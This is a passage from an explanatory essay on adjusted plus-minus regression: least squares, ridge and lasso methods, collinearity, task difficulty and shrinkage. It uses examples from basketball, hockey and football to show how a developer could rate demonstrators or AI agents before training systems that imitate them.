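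In sport, the constant accounts for home advantage. Kharrat and colleagues estimate this advantage at only 0.006 goals and conclude that players perform about equally well home and away. I doubt this, because in their own data home teams win 46% of English Premier League matches and away teams win 28%.

Demonstrators seldom have a home advantage, but some get harder tasks than others. Suppose each of our six pairs now works together four times, and a hard task lowers the score by six points. A manager who knows that A is good gives A's teams a hard task three times out of four, and the other teams one time out of four. If the regression leaves out difficulty, it rates A one point above B, when the true gap is four. The error is the number of points lost on a hard task multiplied by the difference in how often A's teams and the other teams get one, or 6 × (¾ − ¼) = 3. If a hard task lowered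 the score by ten points, A would appear to be worse than B, and a developer might discard the best demonstrator in the pool.

An extra column, with 1 for a hard task and 0 for an easy one, would remove this error, whereas more data would not. Every pair did both kinds of task, so the regression can measure the six-point drop on hard tasks within pairs, and A's rating returns to +4. This would fail if A's teams did only hard tasks and all other teams did only easy ones, because A's column and the difficulty column would then be identical.

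The same bias occurs in hockey. *Evaluating NHL Goalies, Skaters, and Teams Using Weighted Shots* (2012) explains that coaches often start defensive specialists near their own goal and send them out against the best attackers, both of which lower their plus-minus. The regression already adjusts for the attackers, but starting position needs its own term. *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players* (2010) did not include one. Macdonald's later models have one column for shifts that start in the attacking zone and another for shifts that start in the defensive zone.

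When several teams attempt the same task, the analyst can give each task its own difficulty term and estimate it along with the contributions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) did something similar for AI models. It scored each model's teamwork only on tasks the model could solve alone, so weaker models tended to get easier tests. Estimating ability and difficulty together lowered the scores of the top ten entries by 0.1 points on average and those of the other fifteen by 1.8. If each task occurs only once, the analyst needs an outside measure of difficulty, such as traffic density or the number of steps in a recipe.

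Entire groups can also differ. Kharrat and colleagues rated footballers from eleven European leagues. Without an adjustment, players in weak leagues would look too good because they faced worse opponents, so the study estimated each league's strength from players who moved between leagues. If two offices never exchange staff, we cannot tell from team scores whether one has better people or easier customers.

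A context term should describe conditions that the demonstrators did not create. The number of dirty plates at the start of a session is a fair adjustment. Adjusting for the number at the end would excuse a cook who makes a mess, because that number depends partly on the cooks. Kharrat and colleagues avoided a related mistake by leaving team strength out when they estimated teams' chances of winning. The players' own columns already represent team strength, and counting it twice would penalise players on good teams.

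Even a careful set of context terms may miss what the manager knew when assigning tasks. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) lists the selection of minutes among the difficulties of adjusted plus-minus, since coaches decide who plays and when. An analyst should ask whoever assigned the tasks how they decided, and record their reasons as columns where possible.

### What Rosenbaum found

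Rosenbaum fitted this regression to the 2002–03 and 2003–04 NBA seasons and gave the later season twice the weight. Each of the 420 players who played at least 250 minutes over the two seasons had a column. The remaining players formed the reference group. Rosenbaum then shifted all the ratings so that the average player's rating was zero.

Kevin Garnett came first, at 19.3 points per 100 possessions above the average player. The estimate was precise enough to separate him from most of the others in the top ten. Ilardi's ratings for 2006–07 again had Garnett at the top, nearly tied with LeBron James, although Garnett's team had a poor record and his four fellow starters all rated below average.

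Besides the six surprising names with large standard errors, Rosenbaum's top twenty included three that luck did not seem to explain. One of them, Jeff Foster, had replaced an All-Star, and his team finished with the best record in the league.

The standard errors come from the same matrix as the ratings. If the variance of luck is σ²/w, the variances of the estimates are on the diagonal of σ²(XᵀWX)⁻¹, once the analyst has fixed the zero point. In the original example with 24 episodes, if luck typically moves each score by three points, the estimated difference between A and C has a standard error of 1.7 points. It is higher for A and B, at 2.1 points, because they spent eight of their twelve episodes together and only the other four help to tell them apart.

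## Demonstrators who nearly always work together

When people take part in many of the same episodes, their individual effects are hard to separate. This problem is called collinearity, and A and B in the four-demonstrator example were a mild case of it. It gets worse the less often partners work apart, and collecting more episodes helps little if they stay together in those too.

The best-known case is Henrik and Daniel Sedin, twins who played hockey for the Vancouver Canucks. *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players*, Macdonald's first paper on the subject, covers three seasons of play when both teams had equal numbers of players on the ice. Henrik spent 83% of his ice time with Daniel. Daniel, who played a little less, spent 92% of his with Henrik. Among players with at least 700 minutes a season, the twins' ratings had the two largest standard errors, about 0.33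 goals per hour each. Ryan Getzlaf, who spent 83% of his time with one teammate, came next at 0.29. Lee Stempniak played fewer minutes than either twin, but for three teams, and his standard error was only 0.18.

The regression gave Henrik most of the twins' credit for attack and Daniel most of the credit for defence, although the team conceded few goals with Henrik on the ice. Henrik ranked fourth in the league in attack, and Daniel was outside the top ten. Macdonald's 2012 ratings reversed this order, with Daniel fourth and Henrik outside the top ten. These ratings added a fourth season and power plays (when the other team is a player short) and used ridge regression, so some of the change may be real. Even so, a developer would be unwise to choose between the twins based on either ranking.

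*Measuring Player Contributions in Hockey*, from the magazine Chance, points out that hockey is especially prone to this problem because forwards go on and off the ice in fixed groups called lines. The problem also occurs in football, where teams in Kharrat and colleagues' data could make only three substitutions a match, and two central defenders often play nearly every minute of a season together.

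### When least squares has no single answer

Josephs and Upton (2024), in *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, invented a ten-minute game in which a team of five uses three players at a time. Player A always plays with player B, but B plays one minute without A, and the team loses that minute by two points. Least squares rates A at +2 and B at 0, and these ratings fit every stint perfectly.

The split between A and B depends entirely on that one minute. If the team had lost that minute by one point, A and B would both be rated +1. If the team had drawn it, A would be rated 0 and B +2. Their combined rating is +2 in all three cases, and nobody else's rating changes.

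If A and B had always played together, their columns in the design matrix would be identical. Adding any number to A's rating and subtracting it from B's would leave every prediction unchanged, so least squares would have infinitely many equally good solutions. This is worse than the arbitrary zero point in the previous section, which did not affect the differences between people.

The four demonstrators show how new teams supply the missing information. Their true contributions are +4, 0, 0 and −4, and each pair scores 10 plus the sum of its members' contributions. The table shows what an analyst can learn from some of the pairs if luck doesn't affect the scores. Its last column gives the ratings from ridge regression with a tiny penalty, which chooses the set of ratings with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the scores perfectly.

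| Pairs observed | Known gaps between individuals | Ridge ratings of A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB, CD | None | +2, +2, −2, −2 |
| AB, CD, AC, BD | B − C = 0, A − D = 8 | +4, 0, 0, −4 |
| AB, CD, AC, BD, AD | All | +4, 0, 0, −4 |

With scores for only the pairs AB and CD, we can tell that A and B together contribute eight points more than C and D together. Ridge regression fits both scores perfectly, but it rates B four points above C even when the two are equally good.

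Adding AC and BD makes some comparisons possible. A scores the same with B as with C, so B and C are equal. C scores eight more with A than with D, so A contributes eight more than D. But the gap between A and B is still unknown. Every team has one member from {A, D} and one from {B, C}, so raising both ratings in one group and lowering both in the other by the same amount doesn't change any predicted team score.

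Ridge regression gets the right answer in the second row only because the two groups are equally good on average. If B and C each contributed 6 points instead of 0, every score would rise by 6, and ridge regression would add those 6 points to the constant. It would still rate A 4 points above B, although B would now be 2 points better than A.

If luck doesn't affect scores, a single episode with A and D together is enough to work out all the gaps between the demonstrators. If A scores 10 with D and 14 with C, D contributes four less than C, and the remaining gaps follow. Luck makes one episode weak evidence. Suppose AB and CD worked together eight times each, AC and BD twice each, and AD once, and luck typically moves a score by three points. The standard error is 1.7 points for the gap between A and D but 3.4 for the gap between A and B. More episodes with the other four pairs can't reduce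 the standard error for A and B below 3, because the comparison still depends on the one AD score. Three more AD episodes would reduce it from 3.4 to 2.2.

### Fixed roles

The same problem arises whenever people keep to one job. Suppose A and D are planners, B and C are executors, and every team has one of each. Adding five points to every planner's rating and subtracting five from every executor's leaves every predicted team score unchanged. If each team had one planner and three executors, adding three points to every planner's rating and subtracting one from every executor's would do the same. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) describes the same ambiguity in studies that estimate effects for both workers and firms, or for both students and teachers.

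An analyst can still rank planners against planners and executors against executors. Scott Powers's lecture notes *Plus-Minus Models* (2024) set a separate reference point for each role when players have different jobs, as batters and pitchers do in baseball. A planner's rating of +3 then means three points above the reference planner, so comparing it with an executor's +2 is meaningless.

In Macdonald's first hockey ranking, five of the top six players by goals per season were goalkeepers. The regression had no columns for players with fewer than 4,000 shifts. In effect, it inadvertently compared goalkeepers with rarely used goalkeepers and skaters with rarely used skaters. The ranking therefore doesn't show that a good goalkeeper is worth more than a good forward. Macdonald recommends other statistics for judging goalkeepers.

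The rating of someone who fills a role almost all the time can also absorb effects that belong to the whole team. A hockey team may use one goalkeeper for 90% of its minutes, so his column in the regression is almost a column for the team. When Macdonald tried giving goalkeepers ratings for attack, Henrik Lundqvist of the New York Rangers got an extremely high rating, and several of his teammates' ratings fell. Three Detroit goalkeepers got very low ratings, and several Detroit skaters' ratings rose. Coaching could partly explain these results, but the goalkeepers' estimates were too noisy to trust.

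A person who works in both roles could link the two scales, but only if they are equally good at both, which is often doubtful. A developer usually doesn't need the link, because they can pick the best planners and the best executors separately and train one imitator for each role.

### How much mixing is enough

Even within a role, comparisons depend on how often people change partners. The next table varies only how often they do so. The two planners and two executors always complete 20 episodes in total, and luck again moves each score by about three points. The usual pairs are AB and CD, and the mixed pairs are AC and BD.

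| Episodes per usual pair | Episodes per mixed pair | Connectivity λ₂ | Standard error of A − D | Standard error of (A + B) − (C + D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No estimate | 1.3 |

As the pairs become more fixed, the planners get harder to compare, while the comparison between the two pairs gets more precise.

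The connectivity measure λ₂ comes from Jochmans and Weidner, who treat the data as a network, with a dot for each person and a line for each episode two people share. λ₂ is zero if the network falls into separate pieces and small if only a few episodes connect its parts. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix, A contains the number of episodes each pair of people shares, and D has each person's total number of episodes on its diagonal.

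Their main result puts limits on the variance of a person's rating:

σ²/d − 2σ²/m ≤ variance ≤ (σ²/d)(1 + 1/(λ₂h)) − 2σ²/m

Here σ² is the variance of luck, d is the person's number of episodes and m is the total number of episodes. The quantity h is larger when the person's partners have also worked a lot with other people. If λ₂h is large, the variance is close to σ²/d, which is about what it would be if everyone else's contribution were known. If λ₂h is small, the variance can be much larger, even for someone with many episodes. The result applies directly to two-role teams and one-against-one contests. For larger teams, an analyst can calculate the variances from the regression matrix.

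Jochmans and Weidner applied this to 11,945 elementary-school teachers in North Carolina, linking two teachers if they had taught the same pupil. Few teachers change schools, and λ₂ was only 0.0039. The true variance of a teacher's rating was on average about 2.5 times σ²/d, so standard errors based on σ²/d were about 40% too small. In a network of 365 British occupations, linked by workers who moved between them, λ₂ was 0.33 and σ²/d was only about 3% off. More years of data would not automatically make comparisons between schools more precise, because those comparisons depend on teachers who move.

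Some demonstrators' ratings can be unreliable even when λ₂ is high. If forty executors each worked once with the same planner, λ₂ would be 1, but each executor's rating would depend on a single episode.

### Checking for the problem

The simplest check is the share of time each person spends with their most frequent partner. An analyst should calculate it for both members of a pair, since a newcomer may spend all their time with a veteran who has many other partners. This check can miss fixed roles. In the first row of the last table, nobody spends more than half their time with one partner, yet an analyst cannot use the scores to compare a planner with an executor.

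The analyst should also look for groups that never share a member, such as the two offices in the previous section. A regression with one constant for everyone may still rank people across the offices, but the ranking assumes that both offices had equally easy work. The analyst can avoid this assumption by giving each office its own constant and ranking people only within offices. Similarly, in data from contests, groups that never compete against each other or exchange members each need their own zero point. Jochmans and Weidner note that researchers usually analyse only the largest connected group.

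Eigenvalues can reveal problems that are hard to see in a list of teams. For teams of equal size, the analyst can leave out the constant column and calculate the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern of changes in the ratings and measures how much those changes would affect the predicted scores. If an eigenvalue is zero, the ratings could change in that pattern without affecting any prediction.

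For pairs, XᵀX is the matrix graph theorists call the signless Laplacian. According to *Contributions in Algebraic Graph Theory* (2026), it has one zero eigenvalue for each connected group that splits into two sides with links only between the sides. The pairs AB and CD form two such groups, so there are two zeros. Adding AC and BD joins them into one group, which leaves one zero. *Graphs with zero as a main eigenvalue of the signless Laplacian* (2026) gives the corresponding eigenvector, which is +1 for everyone on one side and −1 for everyone on the other. A developer who has no record of people's roles could infer the roles from those signs.

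An eigenvalue slightly above zero means the data contain little information about a comparison. *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) uses the smallest eigenvalue to measure how far a connected network is from having two such sides. When AB and CD have eight episodes each and AC and BD have two each, the eigenvalues are 0, 4, 16 and 20. Adding one AD episode raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.95, still far below the others.

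The most useful check before choosing between two people is the standard error of the difference between their ratings. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two ratings' variances minus twice their covariance. In Macdonald's first paper, Daniel Sedin's overall rating was 0.71 goals per hour and Henrik's was 0.42, a difference of 0.29. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.46. The true figure is probably higher, because any credit the regression wrongly assigns to one twin tends to come from the other. For the same reason, their combined rating of 1.13 is probably more precise than it would be if their errors were independent.

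### Splitting the credit or rating the pair

Kharrat and colleagues argue that two players who are always together should get identical ratings. They favour ridge regression on this point because it automatically divides credit equally among players whose columns in the data are identical. The lasso, a related method with a different penalty, tends to give all the credit to one of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assign equal credit to two demonstrators who appear only once, in the same team.

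If nothing distinguishes two partners, an equal split is the best single guess, and it is a fair way to share a bonus. It also prevents some absurd ratings. Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time with Nicklas Lidstrom. Macdonald's least-squares estimates for attack on the power play put Lidstrom near 4 goals per hour and Datsyuk, one of the best forwards in the league, below zero. The published ridge ratings were much more believable, at 1.37 for Lidstrom and 0.77 for Datsyuk.

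But a developer who sees two equal ratings may take them as evidence that the two people are equally good. In the kitchen from the first section, Ana adds six soups and Carl takes away two. If they always cooked together, splitting their combined +4 equally would rate each at +2. Carl would then rank above Ben, who adds one soup, and the system might learn from Carl to stand in front of the counter.

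Ridge regression would give Ana and Carl equal ratings however often they repeated the episodes. The usual standard error of the difference between their ratings would therefore be zero, even though the scores contain no information about the difference in their quality.

Rating the pair as a unit avoids this. The analyst can replace the two members' columns with one column for their combined contribution and another for the gap between them:

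A·x_A + B·x_B = (A + B)·(x_A + x_B)/2 + (A − B)·(x_A − x_B)/2

Here x_A and x_B are the entries in the two original columns. Without a penalty, this is the same regression as before, but it reports what the data measure well separately from what they measure badly. If the two demonstrators always work together, the gap column contains only zeros, and the analyst should drop it and report the gap as unknown. If they sometimes work apart, a sensible rule is to treat them as a unit whenever the standard error of the gap is larger than the differences the developer cares about.

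Josephs and Upton's method sounds similar but has a different purpose. It keeps each player's column and adds one for each pair, to estimate whether two players do better or worse together than their separate ratings imply.

A rating for the pair is sometimes all the developer needs. If the trained system will also work in pairs, the developer can train one imitator on each partner and use the two together, without knowing who contributed what. If the developer wants to imitate only one of them, choosing between them requires evidence about their individual behaviour or new episodes in which they work apart.

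The same approach works for some larger groups. Jacobs notes that basketball analysts can avoid collinearity between teammates by rating a whole five-player line-up, provided it has played enough. But teams use hundreds or thousands of line-ups in a season, most of them for only a few possessions. An analyst should therefore combine only people whose individual contributions the data can't separate.

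## Demonstrators with few episodes

A demonstrator who took part in few episodes can get an extreme rating through luck alone. *Maximizing performance with an eye on the finances* (2019) points out that ordinary adjusted plus-minus in football tends to give players with few minutes very high or very low ratings. In hockey, Macdonald found that least squares placed Brandon Dubinsky among the league's elite attackers on the power play, probably because he had played so little in that situation.

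The usual way to handle demonstrators with few episodes is ridge regression, which keeps everyone and pulls their ratings towards zero, most strongly for the people with the least data. A developer could instead discard everyone with a short record, but in some collections, such as Franzmeyer and colleagues' StarCraft teams, this would leave almost nobody.

### Adding a penalty to least squares

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large ratings to the least-squares sum, so it minimizes

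sum over episodes of w × (actual score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of squared ratings

The analyst chooses λ, a positive number. When λ is close to zero, the penalty hardly matters. As λ grows, all the ratings move towards zero. The solution is

β̂ = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWy

where I is a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λ to the diagonal guarantees that the equations have a single solution, even for two people who always work together and so get equal ratings. Watts and colleagues leave the constant out of the penalty, which means putting a zero in its place on the diagonal of I. This matters for teams without opponents. A penalty on the constant would pull a kitchen's average output towards zero soups, and the regression would make up the difference by raising every cook's rating.

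The effect is easiest to see for one newcomer whose teammates we already know well. Subtracting the constant and the teammates' contributions from each team score leaves a residual, which is the newcomer's contribution plus luck. If the newcomer has n residuals r₁, …, rₙ, ridge regression chooses the rating b that minimizes Σ(rᵢ − b)² + λb². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σrᵢ = (n + λ)b, so

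b = n/(n + λ) × mean residual

Ordinary least squares would give the same answer if the newcomer had also taken part in λ imaginary episodes with a residual of zero.

We can also derive λ from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about contributions before seeing any scores. Suppose luck has a normal distribution with variance σ², and contributions in the pool have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a contribution b after seeing the residuals is proportional to

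exp(−Σ(rᵢ − b)²/2σ²) × exp(−b²/2τ²)

The most probable b minimizes Σ(rᵢ − b)²/σ² + b²/τ². Multiplying this by σ² turns it into the ridge formula with

λ = σ²/τ² = variance of luck / variance of contributions

The penalty should therefore be large when luck is large compared with the real differences between demonstrators. The same calculation shows that, after n episodes, the contribution has a normal distribution with mean b and a remaining variance of σ²/(n + λ).

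### A newcomer and a veteran

Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 12 points per episode and contributions have a standard deviation of 3. Then λ is 144/9 = 16. The next table compares a newcomer who has done very well in four episodes with a veteran who has done fairly well in 64.

| | Episodes | Mean residual | Share kept | Rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
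| Newcomer | 4 | +10 | 4/20 | +2.0 | 2.7 |
| Veteran | 64 | +4 | 64/80 | +3.2 | 1.3 |

Least squares puts the newcomer six points ahead, whereas ridge regression puts the veteran 1.2 points ahead. The difference between their contributions has a standard deviation of √(7.2 + 1.8) = 3 points, so the newcomer still has about a 35% chance of being the better demonstrator.

The estimate keeps only a fifth of the newcomer's average because luck causes most of the variation in four-episode averages. Among 100 newcomers with four episodes each, the mean residuals would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the best would typically be about +17. We should expect only about 3.4 of those 17 points to reflect that demonstrator's quality.

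In a real regression, the teammates' contributions are uncertain too, which adds to these standard deviations.

### Sill's test on unseen games

The case for ridge regression in basketball rests largely on an experiment by Sill. Analysts had no agreed way to decide whether to combine seasons or how to treat players with few minutes. Sill compared the options by testing which version best predicted games left out of the fitting.

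Sill had play-by-play data for three NBA seasons, from 2006–07 to 2008–09, and set aside the games of March and April 2009 as a test. For each stretch of play in a test game, the model predicted the margin from the ten players on the floor, and he added up these predictions to get a predicted final margin. He measured the error as the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual margins. R² is the share of the variation in margins that a method predicts.

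| Method | Seasons used | Error in points | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same home advantage for every game | | 12.58 | 0 |
| Least squares | 1 | 12.76 | Below 0 |
| Least squares | 3 | 12.01 | 0.088 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 11.54 | 0.159 |
| Ridge regression | 3 | 11.47 | 0.169 |

With one season of data, least squares made worse predictions than a model that ignored the players. It overfit, meaning that it fit the luck in its data so closely that its predictions of new data got worse. Two more seasons helped least squares a good deal, but ridge regression did better with one season than least squares did with three.

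Sill describes the improvement as nearly doubling the accuracy. R² did nearly double, from 0.088 to 0.169, but the error fell by only about half a point. Single basketball games involve so much luck that even perfect ratings would leave a large error.

*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* correctly notes that the test was not a forecast anyone could have made before the games, because it used the line-ups that actually played. This matters less to a developer, who wants to explain scores by who took part and doesn't need to predict who will. Sill also tested only one spring, which is a more serious limit. Watts and colleagues later ran a similar test on 16 seasons, and ridge regression predicted about 17% of the variation in margins, close to Sill's figure. They did not test least squares, so their study supports the accuracy Sill found for ridge regression but not the size of its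 improvement over least squares.

Sill's penalties also show how much players differ. For one season the best λ was 2,000, with each possession counting as one unit of exposure. This implies that players' contributions have a standard deviation of 3.3 points per 100 possessions, so about 95% of players would be within six or seven points of average. Kevin Garnett's least-squares rating of +19.3 in Rosenbaum's study would be almost six standard deviations above average.

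With one season of data, ridge regression changed some players' rankings greatly. Steve Blake moved from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd, and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th. These changes must have come from dividing credit differently among teammates and opponents, because pulling each rating towards zero could not by itself move anyone from the bottom half of the ranking to the top half.

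The original 24 episodes of demonstrators A, B, C and D show how this happens. Least squares, where λ is zero, recovers each demonstrator's true contribution.

| λ | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +4.0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | +3.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −3.5 |
| 4 | +2.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 16 | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

B and C are equally good, but ridge regression with a λ of 4 rates B 1.2 points higher. The data measure the gap between the usual pairs, AB and CD, much better than the gaps within them. Ridge regression keeps 16/(16 + λ) of the first gap but only 4/(4 + λ) of the others, so B gets some of A's credit and C gets some of D's blame. When λ is very large, the ratings are tiny and almost proportional to raw plus-minus, so they again partly reflect teammates' quality, which adjusted plus-minus was meant to remove.

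Blake and West may have risen for this reason, or because least squares had wrongly given their credit to other players. Better predictions on average show that ridge ratings are more accurate overall, but not which ranking was right for either man.

### Choosing the penalty

Analysts rarely know the variances of luck and contributions in advance, so they usually choose λ by cross-validation. This takes four steps:

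1. Divide the episodes into, say, ten parts.
2. For each candidate λ, fit the regression to nine parts and measure its error on the tenth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the tenth once, and average the errors.
4. Choose the λ with the smallest average error and refit the regression to all the episodes.

Sill used cross-validation to choose the minimum playing time for an individual rating, the weight of past seasons, and λ before using the test games. The test games were still necessary because the chosen settings may have scored best in cross-validation partly by luck.

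Episodes from the same session should stay in the same part. If a stove was faulty all evening, training on half of that evening's episodes would make the other half easier to predict than episodes from a new evening. Watts and colleagues kept whole games together.

The course notes *Lecture 5* apply ridge regression to the same NBA season as *Lecture 4*. With a cross-validated penalty, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander rose from outside the top ten to first place, and Luka Dončić, Nikola Jokić and Giannis Antetokounmpo were also in the top ten.

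*Lasso Multinomial Performance Indicators for in-play Basketball Data* (Damoulaki, Ntzoufras and Pelechrinis, 2024) found almost the opposite when it rated 717 players from the 2021–22 season. It also chose λ by cross-validation, yet players with under 200 minutes took all of the top 20 places for attack and for defence. This is surprising because ridge regression should pull those players' ratings closest to zero.

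A common software setting could produce this result. Many programs first standardize the columns by dividing each one by its standard deviation. A rarely used player's column is nearly all zeros and has a small standard deviation, so standardizing in effect makes his penalty roughly proportional to his exposure. In the formula for one demonstrator, λ becomes roughly a constant times n, so n/(n + λ) is about the same for everyone. The newcomer with an average of +10 would again rank far above the veteran with +4. I suspect this happened to Damoulaki and colleagues. *Lecture 5* calls it "extremely important" to turn standardizing off when rating players.

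Jacobs instead set λ in proportion to the share of a season's games he had reconstructed, which weakens the protection for small samples. A season with ten games got a λ of about 45, and one with about 300 games got over 1,300. But λ should depend on how much luck there is and how much players differ, and neither changes with the number of games reconstructed. If λ and n both fall by the same factor, n/(n + λ) stays the same, and ten games get no more shrinkage than 300. Jacobs calls the ratings from the smallest seasons highly unreliable.

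Cross-validation can be slow or unstable, so Macdonald compared four ways of choosing λ and used the largest value they gave. One of them divides the variance of luck by the average squared least-squares rating, which is the formula σ²/τ² with that average as the estimate of τ². Luck tends to inflate this average and make λ too low, which is a reason to prefer a larger value.

Macdonald's ridge ratings for attack were more consistent from year to year than his least-squares ratings, although his goal-based ridge ratings for short-handed defence were not. Consistency is weaker evidence than prediction, because a player who keeps the same excellent linemates can get the same inflated rating every year.

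With only a few dozen episodes, cross-validation may barely distinguish a λ of 5 from a λ of 50. A developer can then estimate luck more directly by having the same team repeat the same task and using the spread of the scores as σ. The developer still has to guess a reasonable τ, and should check whether the choice of demonstrators changes when τ is doubled or halved.

### Episodes from long ago

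Using older episodes provides more data on each demonstrator, but people learn and companies update their AI models. Sill gave data from k years ago a weight of Dᵏ, with D between 0 and 1, and chose D by cross-validation. The best D was 0.75 for least squares and 0.25 for ridge regression, so in ridge regression a game from two years earlier counted a sixteenth as much as a current one. Old games reduced the effect of luck on the least squares estimates. The penalty in ridge regression already did this, so recent games could be given more of the weight.

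These weights also reduce a person's exposure. If 16 of the veteran's 64 episodes are from this year and 48 are from last year, a D of 0.25 makes the 64 count as 16 + 12 = 28 current episodes. Ridge regression then keeps 28/44 of the mean residual, or 64%, compared with 80% when all episodes count equally. The best D for basketball players may not suit cooks or AI agents, who may change much faster or not at all.

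An AI agent can change completely when its developer replaces the underlying model. A separate column for each version keeps their results separate, but every new version then starts with no record. *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression* (Gramacy, Taddy and Tian, 2015) gives each player a baseline rating plus an adjustment for each season, and applies the penalty to both. A player's rating therefore stays near his baseline unless a season's results give strong evidence of a change. With one adjustment per version instead of per season, the same model would let a new version of an agent start from its predecessor's record.

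They applied this model to 69,449 goals from eleven seasons. Many players' ratings changed measurably between seasons. The model also included a playoff adjustment for each player, but every adjustment was estimated to be zero, so the data gave no evidence that some players reliably play better in the playoffs. There are few playoff games, however, so modest effects could have gone undetected.

When a system learns from old recordings, the developer should give the most weight to episodes from around the time the recordings were made. A club hires a player as he is now, but a system that learns from last year's recordings copies what the person did last year. If a cook has improved a great deal since then, a rating based mainly on recent episodes would overstate the quality of the old recordings.

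### Ratings of exactly zero

The lasso penalizes the sum of the ratings' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (2020) traces its use for adjusted plus-minus to work by Omidiran in 2011. For one demonstrator with known teammates, the rating b that minimizes Σ(rᵢ − b)² + λ|b| is the mean residual moved towards zero by λ/(2n), or exactly zero if the mean residual is smaller than that in absolute value.

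The lasso corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and allows more extreme values than a normal distribution. If we keep the prior's standard deviation at 3, λ is about 136. The veteran's +4 then becomes +2.9, but the newcomer's +10 becomes 0. The newcomer would need to average more than 17 points over four episodes to get a positive rating.

*Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression* applied this penalty to four seasons of the National Hockey League. In that paper, Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy modelled the log-odds that the home team had scored each of 18,154 goals, all from play in which neither side had a player advantage. The model had a term for each team and each of 1,467 players. Ordinary logistic regression, even without the team terms, ran for half an hour and ended in numerical errors.

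With the lasso, only about 90 players had a nonzero rating in at least one of the two main versions of the model. In this data, the rest were indistinguishable from average, or from their team's average in the version with team terms. Pavel Datsyuk had the highest rating by a wide margin.

The number of players rated zero depends heavily on the penalty. With a very small penalty, 98% of players had non-zero ratings; with a moderate one, 36% did. Michel Ouellet, who had played relatively little, ranked among the best in the league until the penalty reached about two-thirds of the value used for the main results, above which his rating was zero. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy chose a penalty just large enough to remove such players from the top, although a separate Bayesian calculation supported about the same value. Cross-validation worked poorly because players with non-zero ratings in the training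 data often barely appeared in the held-out data.

They concluded that some of the league's highest-paid players, including Evgeni Malkin, were not worth their salaries. I don't think a lasso rating of zero supports that, because a good player can also get a zero when the evidence is too weak to move his rating. Macdonald's ridge ratings for the same four seasons put Malkin seventh in the league in attack. Both results may be right, since Macdonald also counted power plays and the lasso ratings combined attack with defence.

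Damoulaki and colleagues prefer the lasso for basketball. It set more than three-quarters of ratings to zero, and players with under 200 minutes took only a fifth of the top 20 places. All-Stars and regular starters also ranked higher than under ridge regression. This agreement with reputation is reassuring, but it is a limited test because ratings are most useful when they reveal something reputation doesn't. When the researchers tried a more cautious rule for choosing the penalty in a related model, every player's rating became zero.

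I would usually prefer ridge regression for choosing whom to imitate. The lasso is convenient for finding a few people who clearly stand out, but it doesn't rank everyone else.

A full Bayesian analysis keeps more information than either method. It produces thousands of sets of ratings that are plausible given the prior and the data, and it can average over different values of λ. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy estimated the probability that one player is better than another by counting how often he was ahead in these sets. They also compared simulated line-ups and found that the worst players hurt a team slightly more than the best players helped it. If that holds for demonstrators, finding the worst ones deserves at least as much effort as finding the best.

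### What a rating near zero means

A ridge rating near zero can mean that someone is reliably average or that the data contain almost no information about them. Jacobs reports that players with fewer than about 500 possessions all have ratings close to zero, with nearly identical 95% intervals of about −5.7 to +5.7. He writes that these ratings "carry no inferential content about individual player quality".

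A list of ratings should therefore also show how many episodes each person has and how uncertain each rating is. The next table adds two people to the earlier example and keeps the same assumptions about luck and contributions. Its last column gives the chance that a person lowers the team score by more than three points compared with an average demonstrator.

| Demonstrator | Episodes | Rating | 95% interval | Chance of a contribution below −3 |
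| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veteran | 64 | +3.2 | +0.6 to +5.8 | Under 1% |
| Newcomer | 4 | +2.0 | −3.3 to +7.3 | 3% |
| Known to be average | 400 | 0 | −1.2 to +1.2 | Under 1% |
| Seen once | 1 | 0 | −5.7 to +5.7 | 15% |

A developer could not tell from the ratings alone whether a demonstrator is known to be average or has been seen only once. If the developer only wants to keep out harmful demonstrators, they can safely include the one known to be average but should hesitate over the one seen once.

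The method of calculating uncertainty matters too. *Lecture 5* uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of stints, allowing repeats, and refits the regression. Gilgeous-Alexander ranked first in only 58 of 500 samples, and the 95% interval for his rank ran from 1st to about 51st, so the top of a ranking can be very uncertain. But the bootstrap can make ratings based on few episodes look far too certain, because it measures how much a rating varies from sample to sample, and a heavy penalty keeps a newcomer's rating near zero in every sample.

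In our example, repeated sampling would change the newcomer's rating by about 4/20 × 12/√4 = 1.2 points and the veteran's by 64/80 × 12/√64 = 1.2 points. Both ratings would look equally precise, although the newcomer's true contribution is twice as uncertain. The Bayesian posterior variance, σ²/(n + λ), avoids this error if the prior is reasonable.

Shrinkage also favours people with long records. To get a rating of +3, the newcomer would need to average +15 over four episodes, while someone with 64 episodes would need only +3.75. A developer who imitates only people rated above +3 will miss many good newcomers. The same shrinkage makes bad newcomers look nearly harmless, since an average of −10 over four episodes gives a rating of only −2.0.

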